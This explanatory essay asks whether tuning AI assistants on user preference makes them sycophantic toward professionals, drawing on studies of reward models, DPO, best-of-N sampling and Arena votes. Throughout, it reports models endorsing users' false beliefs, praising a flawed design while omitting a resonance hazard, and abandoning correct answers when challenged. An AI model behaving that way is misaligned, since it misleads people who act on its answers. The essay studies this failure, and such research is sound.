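# Does tuning AI models for user preference cost professional users honest or useful answers?

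## How assistants are tuned to user preference, and what might be traded away

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that learn to write by predicting the next words in enormous collections of text. This training makes them fluent but not yet helpful, so developers add preference tuning, which trains the model towards answers that people choose or rate highly. Researchers suspect that people may choose answers that agree with them, flatter them or look thorough, and that a model tuned on those choices may learn to agree, flatter and pad. This would matter most for professional users, meaning people who use an assistant for work in a field they are trained in, such as doctors, engineers, lawyers and researchers. They often need answers that are short, critical and correct, and they will act on them.

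Suppose an engineer asks an assistant to review her design for a steel bracket that will carry a pump, and says she is pleased with it. Her calculation shows that the bracket can bear several times the pump's weight, but she has not checked vibration. The bracket's natural frequency is close to the pump's running speed, so in service it will shake until it cracks. A page-long answer might praise the safety margin, go through the drawing under headings and suggest a tidier bolt pattern, but never mention the resonance. Another answer might take three sentences to name the resonance and tell her which frequency to check. If she sees only the long answer, she has no reason to rate it poorly. If she sees both, she may check the frequency and pick the short one, or she may trust the long one because more work seems to have gone into it.

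### The training steps

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the method that later work treats as standard. They turned OpenAI's GPT-3, a model that only continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. Contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. Then, for about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so the method gathers many judgements with little work. These contractors are raters, meaning anyone, paid or not, whose judgement of an answer feeds into training or evaluation.

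The comparisons train a reward model, a second network that learns from raters' choices to give any answer a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians have used since 1952. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

This is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula fits the raters' choices. Adding ten points to every answer changes no prediction because only differences count, so a high score means "better than the alternatives" and doesn't guarantee that the answer is good. The score is also a single number that combines whatever swayed the raters, whether correctness, tone or length.

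Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left unchecked, this would push the assistant towards strange text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as the average score minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. The ideal tuned model would give each answer its probability under the starting model multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

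Suppose the starting model writes the approving review one time in five and the critical one otherwise, and raters prefer the approving review 73% of the time, which corresponds to a one-point lead in score. The tuned model then writes the approving review about 40% of the time with β at 1, 65% with β at 0.5, and 93% with β at 0.25. A preference of roughly three to one among raters can therefore become almost uniform behaviour in the model. Lowering β increases optimisation pressure, which is how hard training or selection pushes a model towards high-scoring answers. Real training only approximates this ideal solution, but it shifts the model in the same direction.

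Direct preference optimisation reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that, in the ideal solution, the ratio between an answer's tuned and original probability gives the answer's score, up to a constant that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. They put that ratio into the Bradley-Terry formula and trained the assistant directly on the raters' choices between pairs of answers, so those choices still determine what the model learns. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly where the model still ranks the pair the wrong way round.

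A developer can also select among an assistant's answers without changing the assistant itself. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score, so a larger N optimises harder for that score. If a model writes approving reviews of the bracket a fifth of the time, and every approving review outscores every critical one, best-of-16 sampling will return an approving review 97% of the time.

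Tuning favours pleasing answers over true ones only if the raters do. Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time, and that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They also saw raters' habits carry over to the model. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that such hedging came from their instructions to raters to reward epistemic humility.

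Developers tune current assistants using several signals. OpenAI grades answers on whether they are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its behaviour guidelines and liked by users, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The developer therefore decides how much users' liking counts. When OpenAI withdrew a flattering update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, it thought it had given too much weight to a new signal from user ratings.

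### Who judges, and what they can see

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 raters through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. A paid rater sees a prompt, several candidate answers and a page of instructions. The prompt usually comes from a stranger, and the rater cannot see what the answer is for. Pairs of raters agreed about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one rater, to save money. The instructions generally told raters to skip questions beyond their expertise. This sensible rule probably means that questions like the engineer's are rare in the data, or that the raters who get them judge the answers by how well they read.

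Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons let the user judge the answer. She knows her purpose and her field, which the contractor does not. But she usually sees only one answer, which doesn't show her what a better review would have found.

In a product A/B test, a company gives a new version of the assistant to a small group of users and compares the results with those of the old version. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Many users therefore judge the new version without meaning to, by continuing to use it or not. OpenAI uses the results to decide what to release, and this selection is a further source of pressure to optimise for user preference.

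Public voting sites let anyone compare models. The best known is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, which opened in 2023 and had collected over three million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad"; the names appear only afterwards. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the site sets no grading rubric because a consistent one would be hard to impose on so many people. The site ranks whole models with the Bradley-Terry formula. Nobody can pick out engineers' votes afterwards, because the public log that Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* identifies a voter only by a code derived from a network address. Analysts can, however, apply style control, a statistical adjustment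 that removes the effect of length and formatting from preference votes.

On voting sites and with thumbs buttons, the person who asked the question also grades the answer. That person knows what they wanted, while a paid rater may misread it, as Ouyang and colleagues concede. But the person who asked may also hold a mistaken belief that the answer should correct. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that training on askers' own ratings makes models more agreeable than training on independent raters' judgements, but they have not tested this.

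### What a rating mixes together

Approval is how much a person likes an answer when judging it, while benefit is how much the answer serves the person's purpose, judged by the results of using it. The engineer can approve of a review within a minute, but its benefit shows only after the pump has run for some months. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI similarly distinguished short-term feedback from long-term satisfaction and promised to give the latter more weight. Long-term satisfaction is closer to benefit, but it is still a report of what the user likes, and an engineer whose bracket cracks may never connect the crack with a review she read months earlier.

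Sycophancy is endorsing or flattering a user where accuracy or sound judgement calls for correction. A model that praises the bracket because it cannot work out a natural frequency is incompetent, and Shapira and colleagues deliberately exclude such failures from their definition. Researchers can tell the two apart by changing what the user says while keeping the work the same. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) asked five assistants from 2023 to comment on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, sometimes adding that the user liked the text or had written it. Comments on the same text were frequently more positive when the user added this. The engineer's situation is similar, since she began by saying that she was pleased.

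An answer can be honest but not useful, or the reverse. Ouyang and colleagues treat honesty as a match between what a model states and what it "believes". Because nobody could determine a model's beliefs by inspecting its network, they instead measured truthfulness, meaning whether the statements are true. A review that lists forty conceivable failure modes, including resonance, may be entirely truthful and still useless to someone with only an afternoon to spare. A review can also be useful because it names the right fix, yet dishonest because it reports a simulation that never ran.

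Bluntness is also separate from accuracy. The two bracket reviews differ in length, warmth, layout and correctness, so no one can tell from a vote between them which of these decided it. A curt review could miss the vibration and wrongly condemn the bolts, while a kind, well-organised one could identify the resonance in its first line.

Professional users are experts on only some of the questions they ask. The engineer can judge a stress calculation, but she is a lay reader when she asks the same assistant about the liability clause in the pump contract, and perhaps when she asks which statistical test suits her fatigue data. Even in her own field, she asked for a review because she might have missed something, and on any point she did miss, she is for the moment no better a rater than anyone else.

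A model's default behaviour is what users get if they don't change its settings or tell it how to respond. OpenAI sets out defaults for honesty, factuality, personality and style in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The Decoder reported that the company wanted future models to act like "a firm sounding board" and stop doling out praise. In training, a written aim like this competes with whatever the preference data reward.

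### Three claims about the trade-off, and four views

The strongest claim about a trade-off between pleasing users and serving them is that it is unavoidable. On this view, people will always like some answers that serve them badly, so any model tuned to be liked must give up some benefit. InstructGPT's gain in truthfulness is evidence against this being true for all questions. Establishing it even for a narrower class of questions would require showing that no choice of raters, timing or weighting produces answers that are both liked and sound.

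A more modest claim is that the trade-off occurs under present methods. The relevant measure is reward tilt, the amount by which a reward model scores agreement with a user's false belief above correction of it. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user voiced a wrong belief, had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-N sampling, which selects the highest-scoring of several answers, then made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. Optimisation pressure therefore worsens sycophancy only where the tilt favours agreement, which suggests a fault that developers could find and correct. However, the study used questions with known correct answers, which a design review doesn't have.

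Poor measurement of preference may also create the appearance of a trade-off where none exists. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that never changed, and found that the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. Like a "both are bad" verdict, a thumbs-up rates quality in absolute terms, so a falling approval rate may reflect rising standards rather than a worse model. Comparisons can be steady and still be biased, though, as they would be if voters always favoured the longer answer.

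There are four views on whether preference tuning makes answers less honest or useful for professionals. The first is that it rewards agreement over correction. Much of the evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters sometimes choose a well-written answer that confirms a mistake. The second is that preference is a sound guide to useful answers. Chiang and colleagues argue that open-ended work often has no answer key, and they found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of experts. The third is that the problem lies in who judges and when, and that results would improve if raters knew the field or judged an answer after it had been used. The fourth is that one default cannot serve both the public and professionals. OpenAI has conceded that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference".

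## The view that preference tuning rewards agreement over correction

The argument that preference tuning teaches assistants to agree has three premises. Raters sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects the user. A reward model trained on their choices learns to score agreement highly. Optimising for that score then makes the assistant agree more often. If all three hold, a developer can produce a sycophantic assistant without intending to, and the engineer gets an approving review of her bracket because raters preferred approving reviews during training. This requires only that raters tend to favour agreement on some kinds of question, not that they prefer falsehood in general, because the reward model scores answers to each prompt against one another.

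### What raters reward

Later work mostly starts from two tests by Sharma and colleagues. In one, they took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of comparisons that Anthropic had collected to make its models more helpful. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to what the user believed. They then used a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature raises an answer's chance of being preferred when the other features are equal. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices in a held-out sample, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. So the 23 features probably cover much of what a reward model could learn from these choices.

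Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer won, although its exact rank depended on how the analysis was set up. The effects were modest, with no feature changing an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Truthful answers also won more often. Users are often right, and an answer that matches a correct belief may deserve to win, so the regression does not show that raters reward error.

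The other test used only false beliefs. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, and sorted them into eight difficulty levels based on how probable Claude 2 rated each one. For each misconception, they prepared a truthful answer that explained the error and a sycophantic answer that argued for it. The sycophantic answers were strong competitors, because each was the one that a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 candidates. Five crowd workers without internet access then chose between the two answers. They tended to choose the truthful one, but they sometimes preferred the sycophantic one, and did so more often as the misconceptions got harder.

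A rater might choose agreement for at least two reasons. The agreeing answer may seem kinder or more supportive, even to a rater who thinks the user is wrong. Or the rater may share the user's mistaken belief and think the correction is wrong. Shapira and colleagues base their conjecture about askers' own ratings on the second reason, because someone who rates answers to her own prompt is the user and so holds the same belief, while an independent rater will sometimes know better.

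The engineer, for example, believes that her bracket is sound, so an approving review looks correct to her, while a colleague who had worked on vibrating machinery might mark it down at once. The crowd workers in the misconception test were independent in this sense, and Sharma and colleagues expected that to make them more reliable. If the conjecture is right, their results understate the problem for thumbs buttons and public voting sites. OpenAI suspects that a new signal from user ratings helped make the GPT-4o update flattering. That fits the conjecture, but one release is not enough to tell whether the problem was who gave the ratings or how heavily they counted. Independent raters also help less with popular misconceptions, which they are likely to share.

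### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry formula converts a rate of choice into a difference in score. If 62% of raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, the agreeing answer leads by

ln(0.62 / 0.38) ≈ 0.5

A real prompt has many possible agreeing and correcting answers, so Shapira and colleagues compare pairs containing one of each from the starting model. For each pair, they convert the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer into log-odds, as above. They call the average over all such pairs the mixed-pair bias statistic, and prove that it equals the reward tilt if raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula and the reward model has unlimited data. Under those conditions, the reward model neither increases nor reduces the raters' bias.

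Real choices may not fit the formula. Raters might favour A over B, B over C, and C over A, and no set of scores can reproduce that. The tilt in the fitted scores is then at least as large as the raters' bias minus an allowance for the reward model's average error on mixed pairs. If that error is large enough, the tilt can run opposite to the bias. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the raters' bias favours agreement but the fitted scores favour correction.

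Agreeing answers can also win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average score. Suppose four in five agreeing answers are persuasive and beat a typical correction 68% of the time, while the fifth is so plainly wrong that it wins only 2% of the time. Agreeing answers then win about 55% of all comparisons. But a Bradley-Terry model gives a very low score to an answer that wins only 2% of the time, which brings the average for agreeing answers 0.18 points below the average for corrections. A developer who counted only how often raters chose agreement would wrongly conclude that agreeing answers had the higher average score.

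*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no amount of preference data can remove the bias toward agreement. It argues that a choice between two answers leaves out most of what the rater values, and that what remains favors agreement because agreement looks like quality. The point about quantity is sound, since the theorem of Shapira and colleagues already assumes unlimited comparisons, and more votes from the same raters would only reproduce their bias more exactly. But comparing two answers does not in itself favor agreement, because raters who reliably chose corrections would produce a reward model that scored corrections higher. The paper reports no test of its own for this argument.

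Sharma and colleagues tested whether the reward model Anthropic used for Claude 2, which was trained partly on human choices, favored agreement over correction. It scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions they tested. But these corrections were along the lines of "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", and a rater could reasonably mark one down for giving no reason. When the truthful answer explained the error, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic one, although the sycophantic answer still scored higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

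They then tested how much this matters when the reward model picks the answer. They prompted a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 answers to each misconception and returned the one with the highest score. Across all misconceptions, this made sycophantic answers rarer. On the hardest ones, about 75% of the returned answers were still sycophantic, while a scorer that always put truth first would have left about 25%. So for roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, the model had written a truthful answer but the reward model ranked a sycophantic one above it.

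The problem lay partly in what the reward model had learned to reward. When Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them, the same reward model selected less sycophantic answers. It could therefore distinguish truthful answers from flattering ones better than its ordinary scores suggested.

### How optimisation enlarges a tilt

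Ideal tuning weights each of the starting model's answers by e^(score/β). Writing k for 1/β, so that a larger k means more optimisation pressure, Shapira and colleagues derive their main theorem:

change in agreement rate = Cov(A, e^(k × score)) / average of e^(k × score)

Here A is 1 for an answer that endorses the user's false belief and 0 for one that corrects it, and both the covariance and the average run over the starting model's answers. The covariance is positive when agreeing answers carry more weight on average than correcting ones, so tuning increases agreement in exactly those cases. The result is easier to use in the form of odds:

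new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of correcting answers)

When the pressure is low, an answer's weight is close to 1 + k × score. The change then depends on the difference between the two groups' average scores, which is the reward tilt:

change in agreement rate ≈ k × p × (1 − p) × reward tilt

where p is the rate at which the starting model agreed.

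Suppose all agreeing answers have one score and all correcting answers another, with the half-point gap that comes from 62% of raters preferring agreement. A model that starts out agreeing 30% of the time has odds of agreeing of 0.43. Pressure 1 multiplies those odds by e^0.5, or 1.65, so the model agrees 41% of the time. Pressure 4 multiplies them by e^2, or 7.4, so it agrees 76% of the time. Even a 56% preference, which matches the largest effect of any single feature in the regression by Sharma and colleagues, would raise agreement to 53% at pressure 4.

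Because of the factor p × (1 − p), the effect of tuning depends on the starting rate. If a model agreed only 1% of the time, the same half-point gap and a pressure of 4 would raise that to 7%, because training would have few agreeing answers to promote. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning has almost no such effect on a model that stays confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes. They are right that the increase is small in absolute terms, but seven mistaken endorsements in a hundred questions would still trouble someone who acts on the answers.

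Under strong pressure, the average score is a poor guide to whether tuning will make agreement more common, because each group's highest-scoring answers get most of the weight and a few of them can decide the outcome. In the example where agreement wins 55% of comparisons but has the lower average score, agreement becomes rarer at pressures below about 0.1. At pressure 1, however, a model that initially agreed 30% of the time would agree 42% of the time, because tuning discards the absurd agreeing answers and keeps the persuasive ones. Shapira and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which agreement scores higher on average but strong pressure reduces it because a small share of corrections score very highly.

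These formulas assume unlimited comparisons and an exact solution, and real training has neither. Best-of-N sampling is simpler, because an answer's chance of being returned depends only on how its score ranks among the answers the model might give. Shapira and colleagues prove an exact result for this case. With 16 draws, an answer at the 90th percentile of scores is about three times as likely to be returned as to appear in a single draw, while an answer at the median has almost no chance of being returned. Agreement therefore rises if agreeing answers are concentrated at the top of the ranking, whatever their average score.

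In their experiments, the user either tentatively suggested a wrong answer or replied to the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Roughly 30 to 40% of prompts tilted towards agreement. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer, and similar across question sets and reward models of different designs. Because the researchers instructed a model to agree or correct, the scored answers may differ from those it would write without that instruction.

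The best-of-N test partly meets this objection, because it used answers that another model wrote without such instructions, and the tilt still predicted the direction of change. Since most prompts tilted towards correction, the same optimisation pressure makes an assistant more sycophantic on some questions but more truthful on most. Even so, the model was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts after reinforcement learning than before it. This could happen if the tilts towards agreement are larger than those towards correction, or if the tilts towards agreement occur on questions where the model was less certain.

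Sharma and colleagues also found effects in both directions. They tested whether an assistant accepts a wrong answer the user suggests, and whether it repeats the wrong poet's name when the user misattributes a poem. Using the Claude 2 reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers reduced both kinds of error. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the assistant became more likely to repeat the wrong poet's name and to fit its feedback to what the user said they liked. Their explanation is that the reward model scores agreement along with several other qualities, so the outcome depends on which of those qualities accompany agreement in a given task.

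### Agreement before preference tuning

A model may agree too readily even before preference tuning. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined this in SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three families of small open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. The study measured how often each copy abandons a correct answer when the user objects, echoes the user's opinions, and protects the user's self-image when giving advice. Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine combinations of family and measure, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. The average rise was 4.2 percentage points. In every combination, the copy that had only learned to imitate example answers scored at least 92% as high as the preference-tuned copy.

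This is strong evidence that preference tuning was not the main source of sycophancy in these models. It is weaker evidence against the theory of Shapira and colleagues, which describes how tuning changes a model and allows for change in either direction. If tuning favours agreement on a third of prompts and correction on the rest, behaviour may change considerably on individual prompts while the average hardly changes.

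Yang and colleagues also found that the preference data favoured agreement. They identified a direction in each model's internal activations that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, and used it to score training examples. In all three model families, the chosen answers scored higher for agreement than the rejected ones. But the example answers that the models had been trained to imitate scored about as high on average, and there were 7 to 43 times as many of them.

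Raters may have influenced those examples indirectly. Larger models wrote many of them, and those models had been through preference tuning, so a small model could pick up raters' habits by imitation. Yang and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. But the largest rise they recorded after the imitation stage was in OLMo 3, whose tendency to echo the user's opinions rose by 11.7 points during reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

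"Sycophancy" may also cover behaviours with different origins. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models, most of them with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A claim about the answer, included with the question, already influenced every model that had only learned to predict text, and had more influence if it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But these models mostly kept a correct answer when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", while every version with further training dropped it more often.

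That tendency was already present after the imitation stage. Preference tuning then reduced it in Tülu 3, but in OLMo 2 it grew at each stage. Sharma and colleagues had found an extreme form in Claude 1.3, an older assistant, which wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when they challenged it.

Yao and colleagues' findings also qualify the reassurance about confident models. They measured confidence by how far a model's own answer led the alternative before the user gave a view. If the user stated a wrong view along with the question, a large lead usually protected the right answer. If the user waited for the answer and then said "I think the answer is X", the further-trained models switched to X on 61 to 100% of the questions they had got right. For most of these models a large lead offered little protection. OLMo 2 switched every time, even on its firmest answers, while Qwen2.5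 switched on only about a quarter of its firmest. The engineer might therefore get a sound diagnosis of the vibration, only for the model to drop it when she replies that she thinks the bolts are the problem.

Training after the text-prediction stage made models much firmer in their answers without a matching gain in accuracy. A firm model resists a user's correct suggestions as much as wrong ones, which doesn't help a professional who has spotted the model's mistake. A model can therefore have a low rate of changed answers because it resists suggestions in general, not because it can tell which ones are right.

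Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, attribute more sycophancy to preference tuning than Yang and colleagues do. They report that sycophancy in OLMo 3 emerges at that stage, and that six other methods of learning from preferences produced at least as much of it as direct preference optimisation did. The two groups disagree mainly about the size of the effect, since Yang and colleagues also saw preference tuning raise all three scores in OLMo 3, by two to four points each, though in no other model family.

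Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 training examples that their analysis linked to sycophancy. This had little effect, although the same kind of filtering worked against other behaviours. They conclude that the model picked up its tendency to agree from a teacher model, through data that looked neutral, rather than from pairs in which a flattering answer beat an honest one. If they are right, preference tuning can make a model more agreeable even where no rater favoured agreement, and better raters would not fix the problem.

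### Taking agreement out of the score

Where the reward model does favour agreement, a developer could subtract the advantage. Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the score of any answer that endorses a user's false belief. They work out the penalty that stops tuning from increasing agreement while changing the tuned model as little as possible in other respects:

penalty = (1 / k) × ln(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of correcting answers)

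If the formula gives a negative number, the penalty is zero, because tuning is already reducing agreement on that prompt. With the half-point gap, the penalty is 0.5, which brings the model that had reached 76% back to 30%. The penalty doesn't push the rate below 30% because it is meant only to prevent an increase. A model that learned to agree from its example answers, as Yang and colleagues found, would therefore keep that habit.

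Computing a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that prevents sycophancy from increasing on average. They cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their own penalty, so they have not measured how much helpfulness it would preserve compared with cruder corrections.

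The penalty also needs a reliable way to detect agreement during training, which means establishing that the user's belief is false and that the answer endorses it. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can support one through its selection of facts. If the detector misses such answers, they escape the penalty, and optimisation may lead the model to produce more of them. The approving review of the bracket would be especially hard to detect because it endorses the design by leaving out the resonance. A detector could recognise this only by working out the natural frequency itself.

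## The view that user preference is a sound guide to useful answers

A developer who removes the effect of agreement from users' scores is overruling those users. Defenders of preference tuning think developers should rarely do this, because an answer's usefulness depends on what the user wants it for, and the user usually knows that best. The engineer may want a full design review, or she may only want help wording a report on a design she has already tested. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of over 12,000 votes on assistants that search the web, argues for letting users judge answers partly because only they know the intent behind their prompts. It treats the winning answer as the one that suits the user better, not as the correct one.

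Many requests also have no single correct answer. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted the requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. They also trained GPT-3 on two large collections of standard language tasks, and raters preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. Even *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which strongly criticizes Chatbot Arena, accepts that multiple-choice tests fail to reflect open-ended use.

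An answer also helps only if the user reads it. If the engineer gives up halfway through a correct but tangled review, she may never reach the part about the resonance. Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, defends votes for well-presented answers on similar grounds, arguing that communicating well is part of an assistant's job.

The company, then called LMArena, also defended its voting by saying that voters are unpaid and can skip a vote when unsure. It said that some are experts whom labelling firms could not hire, and that about 70% of each month's prompts are new, so developers cannot prepare for them in advance. Developers can still tune a model to win votes. Arena replied to *The Leaderboard Illusion* that any sizeable gain in score must come from a substantially better model, but it was assuming that votes measure what makes a model better, which is the point in dispute.

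If usefulness depends on the person, people should rank models differently. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) inferred a ranking from each of 115 active Arena voters' choices and compared it with the overall ranking. The correlation averaged 0.43, ranging from −0.32 to 0.90 across voters. Some of this spread is probably noise, because one person casts few votes. If the rest reflects real differences in preference, it supports the claim that users' aims differ and weakens the case for tuning one model to their average.

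### What InstructGPT gained and lost

The best historical evidence for this view is still InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of its version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. GPT-3 was a weak baseline, and the largest InstructGPT's win rate against it fell from 85% to 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a few worked examples. But InstructGPT also won about 73% of comparisons with a 175-billion-parameter copy of GPT-3 that had only learned to imitate example answers, so learning from preferences did add something.

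The raters were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues selected them for their ability to recognise sensitive and harmful content and for agreeing with the researchers, not for expertise in any field. A separate group that had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. In the final evaluations, the researchers told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. The win rates therefore reflect the judgement of raters following instructions, and they are better evidence for tuning on careful raters' preferences than for tuning on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

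The clearest gain in accuracy came on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text. InstructGPT invented information in 21% of these answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raters could check these answers against the text. On TruthfulQA, the larger models improved, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. Tuning had made this small model, if anything, a little less truthful, even though raters preferred it to a model over a hundred times larger.

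InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories before adding that no hard evidence supported them. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few prompts with false premises. If so, the tendency came from a gap in the data, not from raters rewarding it.

Tuning also lowered scores on standard tests of reading comprehension, sentence completion and French-to-English translation. The researchers recovered much of the loss by mixing some of the original text-prediction training into the reinforcement learning. Sentence completion scores then rose above GPT-3's, though scores on translation and two reading tests remained lower. Much of the loss therefore seems to have been avoidable. Raters' preferences barely changed after the fix, which suggests that they had not noticed the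 loss.

### Do votes agree with tests of correctness?

Later studies have compared people's choices with the content of the answers. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) scored answers to Arena prompts by the key facts, or "nuggets", they contained. When both the vote and the nugget score produced a winner, they matched about 70% of the time (1,862 matches and 817 conflicts). In a much smaller test, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) found that annotators' choices matched an automated correctness score in 41 of 57 comparisons, or 72%, while annotators saw no difference in another 39. For *Search Arena*, three experts re-judged 100 votes and agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties.

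These figures are close to the 73% agreement between pairs of InstructGPT raters. A voter's choice may therefore match the result of a test of content about as often as it matches another voter's choice, although the prompts in these studies differed. Agreement of 70% is enough to rank models well if the other 30% is random error, which averages out over thousands of votes, but not if voters tend to make the same mistakes.

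Some comparisons of whole models support this view. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.97 between the Arena ranking of 13 models and their ranking on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. However, HotpotQA was the best match among many tests, and with only 13 models, a few close matches are likely by chance. *PersistBench* (2026) found that people preferred models with fewer sycophantic failures, with a correlation of −0.88 across eight models, but this result is based on only 150 ratings from six people.

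Arena's own audit is much larger and less favourable. In July 2026, Arena reported that it had extracted over 2 million factual claims from answers in about 170,000 pairings and used automated search agents to estimate whether each was true. Preference and factuality scores were only weakly correlated across models, and Arena called them "largely orthogonal". Most of the models that voters ranked highest did worse as factuality counted for more. Arena now offers an optional ranking that gives factuality a 25% weight.

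However, the audit compares only the average truth of the claims in each answer, so a model isn't marked down for avoiding checkable claims. Both reviews of the bracket could get a perfect score, because leaving out the resonance is not a false claim. People's choices also probably track accuracy well when one model is far more capable than another, as InstructGPT was than GPT-3 at following instructions, and less well when all the leading models get most facts right. About 87% of the claims that Arena checked in ordinary chat were true.

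### Clarity as approval and as benefit

In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had GPT-3.5 improve paragraphs from 2022 papers on language processing, using prompts that researchers commonly use for their own drafts. Twenty researchers in the field compared 200 originals with their revisions. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average preference for the revision was 0.44 for clarity and 0.25 for excitement. For trustworthiness it was 0.08, which was not statistically significant, and some readers clearly favoured the human text.

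The readers rated clarity through statements such as "I read this text smoothly and fluently", and nobody tested what they had understood, so the study measured approval. Smooth reading is a benefit if it brings readers to the same understanding with less effort, and they are good judges of their own effort. But Miletić and Falk note that language models often remove references when asked to improve a text. A paragraph without citations may well read more smoothly, but it is less useful to a researcher who needs to trace a claim to its source. A comprehension test, or a task that required finding the evidence for a claim, would show how much the texts that readers found clearer also helped them.

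### The risk of overcorrection

Defenders also worry that training against sycophancy will make models resist correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. The firm models that Yao and colleagues tested resisted both. Suppose the assistant assumed the wrong running speed for the pump, and the engineer corrects it from the data sheet. If it still insists that the bracket will resonate, she loses an afternoon and may ignore its next warning.

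Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, measured how readily models change their answers for users and for credible sources. They gave models claims about the answers to multiple-choice questions, attributing each claim either to the user or to a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. Half the claims corrected a wrong first answer from the model, and half contradicted a right one. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 adopted the trustworthy source's answer only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 looked less sycophantic partly because it changed its answers less often, whoever made the claim. Sonnet 5's 98% is not ideal either, since half the claims were false, although Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that a credible source should carry weight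 even when it turns out to be wrong.

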